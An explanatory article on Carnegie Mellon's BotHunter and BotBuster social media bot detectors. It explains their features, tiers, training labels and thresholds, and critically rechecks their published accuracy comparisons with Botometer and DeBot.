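# BotHunter and BotBuster: how Kathleen Carley's bot detectors work and how far their results can be trusted

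## What a bot detector does and how its errors are counted

A bot detector is a program that uses a social media account's public data (its name, profile, posts and contacts) to estimate whether software runs the account. BotHunter and BotBuster are two such programs from Carnegie Mellon University. David Beskow and Kathleen Carley introduced BotHunter in 2018, and Lynnette Hui Xian Ng and Carley introduced BotBuster in 2022. Each gives an account a bot score, a number from 0 to 1 that rises with the estimated likelihood of automation. Researchers have used such scores to study elections, natural disasters and online hate, mostly on Twitter (now X). Published claims about what share of the accounts in a debate were bots are often based on these scores.

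Carley has a doctorate in sociology and is a professor in Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science, where she directs the Center for Informed Democracy and Social-cybersecurity, according to her university profile. Carley (2020), in *Social cybersecurity*, defines the field as the study of how attackers manipulate people and communities through digital platforms, whereas ordinary cybersecurity is about how they compromise computers and databases. Her group became interested in a detector partly because of particular attacks. In late August 2017 bots attacked a research lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and other bots harassed journalists in Yemen. Beskow and Carley (2018) studied both episodes in *Its All in a Name*. They also complained that the best-known detector needed so much data per account that researchers with large collections could score only a sample, so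 they set out to build models for different amounts of data. Beskow (2020), in *Finding and Characterizing Information Warfare Campaigns*, made detecting bots part of a larger aim, recognising a whole influence campaign quickly.

### Bots, cyborgs and trolls

Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, define a bot as "an automated account that carries out a series of mechanics" on a social media platform. These mechanics act on content and on relationships. A bot may write, share or collect posts. It may also form ties by following or mentioning other accounts, or break up ties, for instance by driving people out of a community with abuse. An account that only follows paying customers to raise their follower counts is still a bot. The definition covers accounts run by any kind of software, including timer scripts and language models.

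Unlike some earlier definitions, this one does not depend on a bot's purpose. Ng and Carley collected 18 earlier definitions from academic work, and several included malice. One of these, from the group's own 2018 paper on BotHunter, used the phrase "malicious automated agents". Many bots are harmless or useful. One in the group's data, @CoronaUpdateBot, posted public health information. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, give the example of @big_ben_clock, which tweeted every hour to imitate the bell. A detector that flags either account is correct. Finding that a quarter of a set of accounts are bots therefore does not show that a quarter are propaganda, which would need separate evidence.

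A troll, in Carley's usage, is a person who seeks to disrupt, often behind a fake persona. If that person types every word by hand, the account is not a bot. A cyborg is a person with help from a bot, and is harder to classify. Beskow and Carley (2020), in *You Are Known by Your Friends*, describe a spectrum of automation and note that on many accounts a computer handles the routine work while a human writes the replies that need some nuance. Their classifier has only two classes, so it must assign every account on the spectrum to one of them. In practice, "bot" in a detector's output means an account that software runs partly or wholly, and how much automation the label requires depends on the examples that the developers used.

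### From labelled accounts to a score

People are bad at telling bots from humans. Ng and Carley cite research in which security students did about as well as random guessing. Checking accounts by hand is also slow. The Pew Research Center studied roughly 140,000 Twitter accounts and used a machine learning tool because it judged that looking at each one would take far too long. Most such tools rely on supervised classification.

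1. Researchers assemble a set of accounts that already carry a label, "bot" or "human".
2. A program turns each account into a list of features, meaning measurable properties. BotHunter's features include the length of the screen name, the age of the account, the number of followers and the average number of tweets per day. A less obvious one looks for sleep. The program sorts an account's tweets by hour of the day and, if there are at least 50 of them, tests whether they spread evenly around the clock, which human tweets rarely do.
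3. A training algorithm searches for the combinations of features that best separate the two labelled groups.
4. The trained model takes the features of a new account and returns a bot score.
5. The user chooses a threshold and counts every account that scores at or above it as a bot.

BotHunter does the third step with a random forest, a collection of many decision trees. The algorithm builds each tree from a different random portion of the labelled data, and each tree classifies an account through a chain of yes-or-no questions about its features. The share of trees that classify the account as a bot can serve as its score.

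Ng (2026) observes in *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents* that researchers usually set the threshold arbitrarily, and that users of the same detector set it differently. For BotHunter, she found a threshold of 0.5 in a study of Russian accounts around the 2016 American election, 0.8 in a study of online hate, and values from 0.6 to 0.8 in a study of the 2019 Canadian election. An account with a score of 0.7 would be labelled a bot in the first study and a human in the second.

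### Where the labels come from

All of this depends on knowing which of the training accounts are bots, and usually nobody knows for certain. Yang and colleagues call this lack of ground truth a critical issue. They say that there is no agreed working definition of a social bot, and that even experienced researchers cannot decide whether some accounts are bots. A published error rate therefore measures how often the detector disagrees with the labels, which may themselves be wrong. Each way of making labels also picks up some kinds of bot more readily than others and, as Beskow and Carley pointed out in 2018, biases the detector towards those kinds.

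The most direct method is to have people look at accounts and decide which are bots. Annotators for TwiBot-20, a widely used collection of labelled Twitter accounts, worked from written criteria. *Detection and impact estimation of social bots in the Chilean Twitter network* lists these as irrelevant or unoriginal tweets, highly automated activity, links to phishing or commercial sites, and near-duplicate posts. The criteria describe spammers fairly well but are a poor fit for bots with varied, topical posts. The collection also kept only accounts on which at least four of five annotators agreed. This makes the labels cleaner but removes ambiguous accounts, so detectors are tested on easier cases than they will meet in real use.

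A honeypot identifies bots without human judgement. In 2011 a team at Texas A&M University set up accounts that posted nonsense, on the theory that only bots would follow them, and caught thousands. This method tends to catch bots that follow strangers at random. A bot built to intimidate a particular journalist has no reason to follow a honeypot, so a detector trained on honeypot data may miss it. Honeypot labels also become outdated. Beskow and Carley noted that the 2011 accounts were still in use as training data seven years later, although bot makers had had time to change their methods.

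Researchers can use platform suspensions to label many accounts at once. Beskow and Carley recorded a 1% sample of Twitter for seven months, then checked which accounts Twitter had suspended. But platforms suspend accounts for breaking their rules, which human spammers also do and some bots may never do. The same problem affects another of their sources, the accounts that Twitter released in October 2018 as the work of Russia's Internet Research Agency. Beskow and Carley describe this set as a mixture of bot, cyborg and troll activity, so a model trained to treat all of it as bots learns to classify some trolls as bots.

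A fourth way to label bots is to look for correlated activity. If many accounts post the same things at the same moments for long enough, coincidence is unlikely. This method finds only bots that work in groups, and there is some evidence that this skews the data. Beskow and Carley mapped 2,000 labelled accounts, placing those with similar features close together. The accounts labelled through correlated activity lay apart from the rest, while the sets from other labelling methods largely overlapped.

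Many of the bots in the 2017 attacks had screen names made of 15 random letters and digits, so Beskow and Carley added a method of their own, searching about 433 million tweets for such names. This yielded 1.7 million accounts. They inspected 100 of these by hand. Thirteen had been suspended or were otherwise unavailable, and the other 87 all looked automated to them. That is a decent result for a simple method, though it depends on their own judgment and a small sample. The accounts are also untypical, as the median one had posted 54 tweets, compared with 8,216 for an ordinary active account. Nearly all their tweets were in English or in one of six languages that do not use the Latin alphabet. French, German and Spanish were not among the languages listed, so something besides automation may have produced some of the names.

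For the "human" labels, Beskow and Carley took 149,372 accounts from Twitter's general stream and tagged them all as human. They did this because hand-picked humans tend to be average users, and a detector trained without celebrities, companies or politicians will misjudge them. As a result, some of the accounts labeled "human" are bots. They cite an estimate that 5–8% of Twitter accounts were automated, which would mean about 7,500 to 12,000 wrong labels, and they accept this as noise. Other estimates at the time were higher. Yang and colleagues report 9–15% of active accounts for 2017, and 15% would mean more than 22,000 wrong labels.

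### Counting the errors

To test a detector, researchers run it on labelled accounts and compare. The most informative version is a held-out test, on accounts from none of the data sets that went into training, because a detector can otherwise earn good marks for recognising the quirks of one labelling method. Suppose the test has 100 accounts, half of them bots, and the detector produces these (invented) results:

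| | Score at or above threshold: "bot" | Score below threshold: "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Humans | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of real bots that the detector finds (40 of 50, or 80%). The *false positive rate* is the share of humans that it calls bots (5 of 50, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of "bot" verdicts that are correct (40 of 45, or 89%). *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are correct (85%).

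Raising the threshold reduces the number of humans wrongly flagged as bots but misses more bots. If a higher threshold leaves only 30 of the 50 bots and 1 of the humans above it, precision rises to 97% and the false positive rate drops to 2%, but recall falls to 60%. The right threshold depends on how the results will be used. Flagging the one human is a serious concern when suspending accounts, but the 20 missed bots may matter more when mapping a network.

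Papers often compress precision and recall into a single number, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives an F1 of 0.84 for the table above and 0.74 for the higher threshold. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two values, so high precision cannot make up for very low recall. However, a useless detector that calls all 100 accounts bots has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which give it a respectable-looking F1 of 0.67. *Macro-F1* deals with this by calculating F1 a second time, with humans as the class to find, and averaging the two scores. The useless detector finds no humans, so its second score is zero and its macro-F1 is 0.33. The detector in the table scores 0.86 on humans, and its macro-F1 is 0.85.

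The 89% precision holds only for a population in which half the accounts are bots, and it falls when bots are rarer.

### Botometer and DeBot

Beskow and Carley measured BotHunter against two existing Twitter tools. The better known is Botometer, from Indiana University, which opened to the public in May 2014 as BotOrNot. Like BotHunter, it is a supervised classifier. It fetched an account's recent data from Twitter, computed more than 1,000 features and returned a bot score, along with six partial scores for categories such as timing, sentiment and network. Its makers found that random forests performed best of the several learning methods they tried. Because some features depend on English text, Yang and colleagues also offered a score that ignored language.

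Botometer no longer works that way. It needed live data from Twitter's API, the interface through which programs read the site, and in February 2023 Twitter was about to end free access. WIRED's *Twitter's API crackdown will hit more than just bots* (2023) predicted that many researchers would lose their data. The successor, Botometer X, is in archival mode, according to a June 2024 notice in *Botometer X Python API* from OSoMe, the Indiana observatory that maintains the tool. It returns stored scores that the team calculated from data collected before June 2023, so it has no meaningful score for an account that opened or changed hands after that date. Indiana University's catalogue entry *Botometer Pro Api* says users can still obtain new scores if they supply the data themselves. The stored scores come from a lighter model, BotometerLite, and not from the versions available to BotHunter's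 developers. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) cautions that scores from different versions are usually not comparable, so nobody can rerun the old comparison by looking the accounts up today.

DeBot, from the University of New Mexico, is unsupervised, so it needs no labelled accounts. It compares the timing of activity across many accounts and flags those that stay synchronized for longer than humans plausibly could. In *On-Demand Bot Detection and Archival System*, Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen reported more than 710,000 distinct bots between August 2015 and February 2017. The project's web page, *What is DeBot?*, is still online and describes a service that archives bots every day, but its latest figure, 730,000, dates from March 2017. Ng says DeBot had a single huge update. Since it also drew on Twitter's stream, it is best treated as a historical archive unless its makers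 say otherwise.

DeBot also supplied training labels for BotHunter. Beskow and Carley took 6,949 accounts from it as known bots and were able to use 5,939 of them to train the model that needed the most data. The two tools' results are therefore not fully independent, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if their definitions of a bot had been developed separately.

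## BotHunter: choosing a model by the data available

BotHunter is a family of models, and the user picks one based on the number of accounts and how much data is available on each. Beskow and Carley sort the data into four tiers. The features are cumulative, so a Tier 3 model also uses the features from the lower tiers.

| Tier | Data per account | Main features | Time per 250 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
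| 0 | One screen name or one tweet's text | Characters or words | Not applicable (text already in hand) |
| 1 | Profile and one tweet | Name, account age, follower count, tweets per day | About 1.9 seconds |
| 2 | Profile and recent tweets (200 or more) | Gaps between tweets, busiest hour and day, hashtags and links | About 3.7 minutes |
| 3 | All of this plus followers' tweets (up to 50,000) | Shape of the surrounding conversation, followers' habits | About 20 hours |

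The times largely reflect Twitter's limits on how fast a program could request data. At the rates in the table, the 104,216 accounts in the group's network from the 2018 Swedish election would take about 13 minutes at Tier 1, 26 hours at Tier 2 and more than eleven months at Tier 3. Every tweet that researchers collected from Twitter came with its author's profile, so a Tier 1 model can also score an old collection without requesting more data, even if Twitter has since suspended some of the accounts.

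Tier 2 adds behaviour over time. One feature measures how irregular the gaps between an account's tweets are, since a simple timer script produces very regular ones. Another flags an account if any of its original tweets has more retweets than twice its number of followers or twice the number of accounts it follows, whichever is greater. An account with 40 followers that follows 100 others would be flagged if one of its original tweets had at least 201 retweets. The rule is meant to catch large groups of bots that spread each other's messages far beyond their natural audience. A person whose joke goes viral would also trigger it, but the random forest also uses many other features.

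### Tier 0: random names

The Tier 0 detector looks only for screen names made of 15 random letters and digits, a pattern Beskow and Carley had noticed among the 2017 attackers. In the first of its two stages, a filter discards every name that is not 15 characters long or that lacks a capital letter, a lower-case letter or a digit. The filter therefore misses the roughly 7% of random names that contain no digit, which Beskow and Carley accepted because they cared more about precision than recall.

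The program then cuts each remaining name into overlapping pairs of characters and gives each pair a weight:

weight = (times the pair occurs in the name) × log(number of names / number of names containing the pair)

Common pairs such as "an" therefore count for little and rare ones such as "q7" for more. The program also counts capitals, lower-case letters and digits, and calculates the name's Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied its characters are:

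H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the name that each distinct character makes up. A name of 15 different characters has an entropy of about 3.9 bits, and one letter repeated 15 times has an entropy of zero. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability that the name is a random string. Beskow and Carley trained it on 200,000 real screen names that they had checked by hand and 200,000 computer-generated strings. It classified 99.6% of names correctly, but that figure measures how well it recognises random strings, not how well it detects bots.

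This detector flagged the 1.7 million accounts described in the previous section, using tweets collected between December 2017 and June 2018. Beskow and Carley checked 1,000 of the flagged names by hand and found that about 1% contained clear words or acronyms and so were probably not random. They call this a false positive rate, but it is the share of flagged names that were wrong. If the same share holds across the whole collection, about 17,000 accounts were flagged wrongly. Beskow and Carley also inspected 100 of the accounts and found no humans among the 87 still available. But if 3.4% of all the flagged accounts belonged to humans, a sample of 87 would still contain none about one time in twenty.

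The flagged accounts had a median age of 224 days and a median of 6 followers, compared with 1,248 days and 277 followers for ordinary active accounts. By late August 2018, Twitter had suspended about 15% of the flagged accounts. The detector is useful for gathering training examples with little effort, but it cannot find a bot with an ordinary name.

### Tier 3: the conversation around an account

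Bots have no colleagues, relatives or old school friends. Beskow and Carley expected that they would therefore sit in differently shaped networks from humans, and that their operators would find this hard to fake. To test the idea they collected data in four steps:

1. Fetch the account's profile.
2. Fetch its last 200 tweets.
3. Fetch its followers, or a random 250 of them if it has more.
4. Fetch the last 200 tweets of each of those followers.

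The limit of 250 followers kept the work to about five minutes per account, or roughly 250 accounts a day. Many accounts have too few followers to be affected by it. Of Beskow and Carley's 297,061 labelled bots, 72.5% had fewer than 250 followers, as did 46.6% of a sample of 22 million accounts. Beskow and Carley used the target's followers rather than the accounts it follows because a bot's operator has much less control over who follows it.

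The program next links two accounts in a network if one has mentioned, replied to or retweeted the other. It leaves out follower relationships because operators can easily fake them, and because including them would connect every follower to the target and hide gaps that help distinguish bots from humans. A human's followers often know each other or share interests, so their conversations connect them, while a bot's followers tend to form separate fragments. The features include the number and size of these fragments, how central the accounts are, and how often three accounts are all linked to one another. BotHunter also measures how similar the followers' texts are and uses another classifier to estimate how many of the followers are bots.

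Tier 3 also applies the sleep test from the previous section to the accounts in the sample and uses the share that show no daily rhythm. The test is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the build-up of an account's tweets over the day and the steady build-up that even posting would produce. The p-value is the probability that an account posting evenly would show a gap at least that large by chance. BotHunter flags the account if the p-value is above 0.5.

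Beskow and Carley overstate this result when they call it strong evidence of a non-human rhythm. A high p-value means only that the data are consistent with even posting, and the minimum of 50 tweets is not much data. A news desk with staff on night shifts could also be flagged. By construction, the test misses about half of the accounts that really do post evenly, because their p-values fall below 0.5. Beskow and Carley also point out that a few lines of code can make a bot stop posting overnight, as a person would. The test is reasonable as one clue among many but should not decide a case alone.

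### Two tests that disagree

In Beskow and Carley's 2020 chapter, the ranking of the tiers depends on which of two tests one looks at. In the first, ten-fold cross-validation, they split the labelled accounts into ten parts, trained a model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. On the combined data, accuracy was 0.80 at Tier 1, 0.83 at Tier 2 and 0.86 at Tier 3. Recall rose from 0.70 to 0.75 to 0.80, and both steps up in performance were statistically significant. (The chapter also contains an accuracy of 0.955 for Tier 3, from a comparison of learning algorithms. Beskow and Carley do not identify the accounts behind it, so 0.86 is the safer number to quote.)

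In cross-validation, though, the test accounts come from the same collections as the training accounts. For the held-out test, Beskow and Carley found 337 new bots by hand and set them against 337 humans from Twitter's general stream, whom they also checked by hand. Random guessing would be right about half the time. All models used a threshold of 0.5, and these are some of the results:

| Tier | Source of training bots | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Humans flagged |
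|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspended accounts | 0.713 | 0.821 | 0.546 | 40 of 336 |
| 1 | DeBot | 0.527 | 0.533 | 0.454 | 134 of 336 |
| 2 | DeBot | 0.675 | 0.691 | 0.683 | 104 of 312 |
| 3 | DeBot | 0.674 | 0.837 | 0.466 | 31 of 312 |
| 3 | Random names | 0.533 | 0.810 | 0.138 | 11 of 312 |
| 3 | Hand-labelled bots (2017) | 0.507 | 0.880 | 0.065 | 3 of 312 |

The most accurate model was now a Tier 1 model, and the Tier 3 models ranged in accuracy from 0.51 to 0.67. Beskow and Carley conclude that Tier 1 seems to generalise best. Their best single model supports this, but their other results support it less well. The average accuracy of the models they list is about 0.57 at Tier 1, 0.59 at Tier 2 and 0.56 at Tier 3. When trained on DeBot's accounts, Tier 2 and Tier 3 models did far better than Tier 1 models. But Tier 3 never beat Tier 2 on the same training data, so the extra hours of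 collection did not improve accuracy on unfamiliar bots.

The reversal happened partly because the tiers were trained on different accounts. The best Tier 1 model was trained on accounts that Twitter had suspended. Nobody could fetch those accounts' past tweets or followers, so the higher tiers could not use them. Tier 3 was trained only on bots that were still online and 7,614 of the 149,372 accounts labelled human.

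The other part is probably overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples. More features give it more ways to do this. Overfitting improves results in cross-validation, where the test bots share those peculiarities, but new bots may not share them. The Tier 3 results fit this explanation. The models recognised bots that resembled their training examples but missed most others, so precision was between 0.81 and 0.92 while recall was never above 0.47.

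The choice of training data had a similar effect. Models trained on bots with random names, bots from the 2017 attack on the Atlantic Council's lab and NATO, or bots from Russia's Internet Research Agency scored highest in cross-validation. Models trained on suspended accounts or DeBot's accounts scored lower but were the best at detecting new bots. Beskow and Carley think this is because those two sets contain a wider variety of bots. *Detection of Novel Social Bots* (2020), by other researchers, supports this explanation. It showed that different kinds of bots have different telltale features, and that supervised detectors perform much worse on behaviour absent from their training data. Training a separate classifier for each kind of bot improved F1 on unseen accounts by 56% on average.

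With DeBot's training data, counting only the accounts that all three tiers flagged as bots did not improve precision. The tiers flagged 95 accounts in common, but 20 of these were human, a precision of 79%, compared with 84% for Tier 3 by itself. The tiers do find different bots, however, with Tier 3 catching 32 that the other two missed.

### Problems with the held-out test

The comparison with Botometer contains an error. In the chapter's table of results, Botometer's F1, accuracy, precision and recall are identical to those of the Tier 1 model trained on the combined data (0.524, 0.657, 0.858 and 0.377). They do not match the counts in Botometer's own row, which are 108 bots found, 200 bots missed, 55 humans flagged and 256 humans correctly passed. From these counts:

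F1 = 2 × 108 / (2 × 108 + 55 + 200) ≈ 0.46

The counts give an accuracy of 0.59, a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.35. Somebody most likely copied the chapter's four figures from the wrong row. The fifth figure, 0.587 for ROC-AUC (how well a detector separates the two classes), does agree with the counts. So Botometer probably did worse in this test than the chapter reports, and BotHunter's lead was larger. DeBot flagged no humans but found only two of the bots.

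The labels have weaknesses too. Beskow and Carley began with a few bots from the Swedish election, Russian propaganda and Middle Eastern conversations, then searched those bots' followers, and the followers' followers, for more. Bots found this way are likely to resemble each other, so 337 of them carry less information than 337 unrelated ones would. Beskow and Carley labeled accounts partly with the help of TruthNest, a tool for assessing whether accounts are automated. They acknowledge that their own rules of thumb may have mirrored BotHunter's, which would inflate its measured accuracy. They add that the test set is modest in size and does not cover every type of bot, and that tuning the threshold for each model might have produced better results.

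Even with perfect labels, a test on about 670 accounts has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points around an accuracy of 0.713. The gap between the best Tier 1 and Tier 2 models is barely larger than that. The Tier 2 and Tier 3 counts also add up to 341 bots, four more than the reported number of labelled bots. Even so, the cross-validation figures are still a poor guide to new data, on which users can expect accuracy nearer 0.7 than 0.86, and perhaps lower.

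### Choosing a threshold

At a threshold of 0.5, the model labels an account a bot when a majority of the forest's trees vote "bot". Beskow and Carley used this threshold to compare the models on equal terms, but they generally recommend 0.6 to 0.8 for actual use. They advise researchers to find the exact value on their own data by trying several thresholds and labelling 50 to 100 accounts by hand each time to estimate the errors. This is good advice, partly because the error rates in the table above apply only at 0.5. The best Tier 1 model missed 45% of the bots at 0.5, so it would miss at least as many at 0.7.

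The worked example is a study of the Swedish election of 9 September 2018. The researchers began collecting tweets before the vote, taking those with political hashtags and those from the Scandinavian region, and gathered 661,317 tweets from 88,807 users. They applied the Tier 1 model to the whole network with a threshold of 0.65, then used Tiers 2 and 3 to examine influential accounts more closely. Several apparent bots stood between communities that otherwise had little contact, and seemed to be trying to connect them with nationalist and anti-immigrant groups.

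This seems a sensible way to use the different tiers. But Beskow and Carley say only that they found 0.65 appropriate and give no error rate for it on the Swedish data. They also chose the hashtags because of reports that bots were using them, so finding many bots there is unsurprising and does not show how common bots were in Swedish political debate generally.

A threshold of 0.70 became the group's standard recommendation after a study of how much scores change over time. Ng, Robertson and Carley (2021), in *On the Stability of BotHunter Scores*, followed 5,000 Twitter accounts for 150 days and tried five thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75. Scores shifted most over the first 20 tweets and levelled off at around 400. The paper recommended 0.70 and at least 20 to 50 tweets per account. Ng (2022), in *Stabilizing a Supervised Bot Detection Algorithm*, summarised the later journal version, which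 set the minimum at 10 days of tweets or 20 tweets for a consistent label, and 20 days or 40 tweets for a consistent score. These minimums are hard to reconcile with Tier 1, whose main advantage is that it needs only one tweet, and the 2021 paper does not specify which tier produced the scores.

At a threshold of 0.75, about 13% of the accounts changed label, one of them 19 times. Ng suggests that accounts which keep switching may be cyborgs, though she did not investigate this. She also writes that 61.9% of accounts first labelled human switched, as did 71.2% of those first labelled bots. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the 13% and contradict her conclusion that bot labels are more stable, so they are better left unquoted.

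The larger limitation is that nobody knew which of the 5,000 accounts were bots, so the study measured consistency, not accuracy. A detector that gave every account a score of 0.9 every day would be perfectly stable but useless. Ng and colleagues report that BotHunter initially labelled almost half of the accounts as bots at the 0.70 threshold, but the figures in their table add up to closer to 60%. Both shares are far above the 5% to 15% estimates for Twitter in the previous section. Without true labels, there is no way to tell whether the sample was unusually rich in bots or many of the labels were wrong.

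Later suspensions are only weak evidence that the bot labels are accurate. Twitter suspended 13.6% of the accounts within six months, and 60% of the suspended accounts had a bot label. Ng reports a statistical relationship between scores and suspension, but 60% is not striking if half or more of all the accounts had a bot label.

### After free Twitter data

The collection times at the start of this section date from when researchers could query Twitter for free. Free access ended in 2023, which affected the higher tiers most because they need more data. Scoring a new account at Tier 2 requires its recent tweets, and Tier 3 can require more than 250 requests, one for each follower's tweets and a few for the account itself. A team without paid access can no longer collect this data routinely.

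Old collections are a partial substitute. Tier 1 still works on any archive that kept the profiles along with the tweets. Tier 2 works only if the archive has a reasonably complete run of tweets for each account. A collection built around a hashtag usually lacks this, so an account that tweeted constantly about other things would look quiet in it. Tier 3 needs lists of followers, but the profile attached to a tweet gives only the number of followers. *BotArtist* (2023), a later bot detector, came with features and predictions for 10.9 million Twitter profiles from the war in Ukraine, released with the "post-Twitter API era" in mind. An archive like that is closer to what Tier 1 requires than to what Tier 3 requires.

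The same shortage affects retraining, because updating Tiers 2 and 3 would mean collecting the histories and followers of thousands of present-day accounts. BotHunter's published models were trained on bots from 2018 and earlier, and Beskow and Carley warned at the time that new bots would probably escape detectors trained on ageing data. Until someone retrains the models, the published accuracy figures describe how well BotHunter worked on Twitter in 2018.

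## BotBuster: scoring accounts when data are missing

BotHunter can score an account only if it has every feature that its model uses. When Ng and Carley compared the tools, Botometer could score only accounts that were still online. Large collections seldom meet either condition. Twitter suspends accounts, owners make them private, and during an election or a protest researchers may not have time to fetch full data on a million users. A common workaround is to enter zero for missing data, but zero can also be a real value, since some accounts have no followers. BotBuster (Ng and Carley, 2023) instead has a separate model for each kind of data, so it can skip the models whose data are missing.

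### Scoring an account with no description

Suppose an account has a user name, a screen name, profile counts and posts, but no description. BotBuster scores it in four steps.

1. A known-information rule looks for two signs that Ng and Carley treat as decisive. A verified Twitter account gets a bot score of 0. An account with "bot" in its names or description, such as "xxUpdateBot", gets a score of 1. In either case the process ends here.
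2. Otherwise the data go to the experts, which are sub-models that each handle one kind of data. There are five, but the description expert stays switched off for this account. Each of the other four returns its own probability that the account is a bot, plus 64 numbers that summarise its input.
3. A gating network, itself a small neural network, turns these summaries into a weight for each active expert. The weights always add up to 1.
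4. BotBuster multiplies each expert's probability by its weight and adds the results. An account with a total of 0.5 or more counts as a bot.

With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Expert | Probability of "bot" | Weight without a description | Weight with a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| User name | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Screen name | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Profile metadata | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
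| Description | 0.20 | – | 0.21 |
| Posts | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Bot score | | 0.53 | 0.46 |

In this example, the account is classified as a bot without a description and as a human with a human-looking one. The example's weights are nearly even because BotBuster's actual weights were, with slightly more on posts and descriptions. Ng and Carley trained the gating network three times for each combination of available data and averaged the weights. They put the number of combinations at 5! = 120, but that counts different orderings of the same data. With five kinds of data, there are only 31 combinations in which at least one is present.

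The name and description experts use BERT, a language model that converts text into numbers. The post expert uses it too, but only on original posts, so it has no input for a bot that only retweets. Ng and Carley built four versions of BotBuster with different post experts. The best, BotBuster-4, analyses posts one at a time and adds measures of sentiment, reading difficulty and vocabulary.

A bot score does not show how many experts contributed to it. When Ng and Carley tested the experts separately, the two name experts each scored a macro-F1 of 62 (the paper multiplies its scores by 100), while the post expert in BotBuster-4 scored 74.5. A score of 0.7 based on a name alone is therefore weaker evidence than a score of 0.7 based on all five experts. Anyone who uses BotBuster on incomplete data should record which fields each account had.

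BotBuster's scores also depend on the number of posts collected. Ng and Carley took 500 bots and 500 other accounts, scored each on a single post, and then added posts five at a time up to 100. Scores changed a lot at first, barely changed after 21 posts and settled after 36, so they recommend collecting at least 36. As with BotHunter, this test measures consistency, not accuracy. They also downloaded each account's posts only once, so the test does not show whether scores stay stable as an account's behaviour changes over months. The Reddit accounts in their evaluation had at most 20 posts each, fewer than the recommended minimum.

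### Verified accounts and names with "bot" in them

The first half of the known-information rule made sense while Twitter gave verification to notable accounts whose identity it had checked. Twitter began selling verification by subscription in late 2022, a few months after the first version of the BotBuster paper. Under the published rule, a bot whose operator buys verification now gets a score of 0, regardless of the experts' scores. Ng and Carley wrote that the signs would need updating as platforms changed. For data collected since the change, the sensible course is to switch off this half of the rule.

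The second half still works for bots that identify themselves. But the example "xxUpdateBot" suggests that the program looks for "bot" inside longer words, in which case it would also flag people called Talbot or Abbott.

The rule could also make BotBuster look better than it is on data sets of verified accounts or self-declared bots. In botwiki-2019, a collection of self-declared bots, the rule settled 49% of the accounts. If all of those were correct, the experts detected about 62% of the remaining bots. Verified-2019 contains 2,000 verified humans, so the rule should have settled every account and BotBuster-4 should have scored 100. Ng and Carley report that the rule settled only 1.3% of them and that BotBuster-4 scored 89, so the rule does not explain that score. Perhaps most of the downloaded profiles lacked the verification field.

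Ng and Carley report that the rule settled 87% of the Reddit accounts, or about 580, but the set has only 500 bots and the verification half of the rule applies only to Twitter. Either the figure is wrong or the rule labeled at least 80 humans as bots. They also give 16% as the average share of accounts with known information, but this is an unweighted average of the percentages for 11 data sets of very different sizes. Across all the accounts, the share is under 3%.

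### The comparison with BotHunter and Botometer

Ng and Carley used ten public Twitter data sets and one they assembled from Reddit, with 87,056 accounts in all. For each test, they set aside a tenth of one data set and trained on the rest of the combined data. BotBuster scored every account, while BotHunter scored an average of 55% of the accounts in each Twitter set and Botometer 52%. These averages give a set of 62 accounts the same weight as one of 50,538. Of all the Twitter accounts combined, BotHunter scored only a little over a quarter and Botometer about a fifth, so the paper's averages understate BotBuster's advantage in coverage.

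The headline averages overstate BotBuster's advantage in accuracy. They are 72.23 for BotBuster-4, 49.61 for BotHunter and 40.63 for Botometer, but BotHunter and Botometer each returned nothing on one Twitter data set, and their averages count that as a score of zero. Without the zeros, BotHunter averages 55.12 and Botometer 45.14. On the nine sets that BotHunter could score, BotBuster-4 averages 70.68. (The paper's table has 63.61 because the total for nine sets was divided by ten.) BotBuster-4's lead over BotHunter therefore shrinks from 22.6 points to 15.6, and BotHunter did better on four of the nine sets.

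The paper also labels its scores inconsistently, as micro-F1 in the text and macro-F1 in the tables. They cannot all be macro-F1, because four of the Twitter sets contain only bots or only humans. On such a set, a single mistake makes the F1 for the missing class zero, so macro-F1 cannot exceed 50, but BotBuster-4 scores between 77 and 98 on the four sets. Micro-F1 would fit, since with two classes it equals accuracy. *Assembling a Multi-Platform Ensemble Social Bot Detector* (Ng and Carley, 2024) lists most of the same BotHunter and Botometer figures as accuracy, so the scores are probably best read that way.

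BotBuster-4's score of 98.38 on a set of 62 political bots raises a further doubt. The score matches 61 correct answers out of 62, but a tenth of that set is only six accounts, so this test may have included accounts the model had trained on.

The one-class sets reveal little about how well a detector separates bots from humans. A program that always answers "human" would get 100 on verified-2019, as BotHunter did. The six mixed Twitter sets are more useful:

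| Data set | Accounts | Humans (%) | BotHunter | BotBuster-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feedback-2019 | Reported by Botometer users as misclassified | 73 | 74.1 | 54.2 |
| varol-2017 | Labelled by hand | 68 | 73.8 | 45.5 |
| gilani-2017 | Sampled from Twitter's stream | 57 | 63.9 | 48.8 |
| rtbust-2019 | Retweeters of Italian tweets | 48 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| stock-2018 | Tweeting about shares | 29 | 37.4 | 79.4 |
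| midterm-2018 | Tweeting about the 2018 US midterms | 16 | 15.3 | 94.1 |

Each tool scores higher on three of the mixed sets. BotBuster-4 has the higher average, 64.9 to 54.6, but without midterm-2018 BotHunter leads 62.4 to 59.0. Ng and Carley also ran BotBuster-4 on only the accounts that BotHunter could score, which is a fairer comparison. Its average on the mixed sets was then 68.1, or 63.7 without midterm-2018, about level with BotHunter's 62.4. Ng and Carley do not say whether BotBuster-4's training data included some of those accounts.

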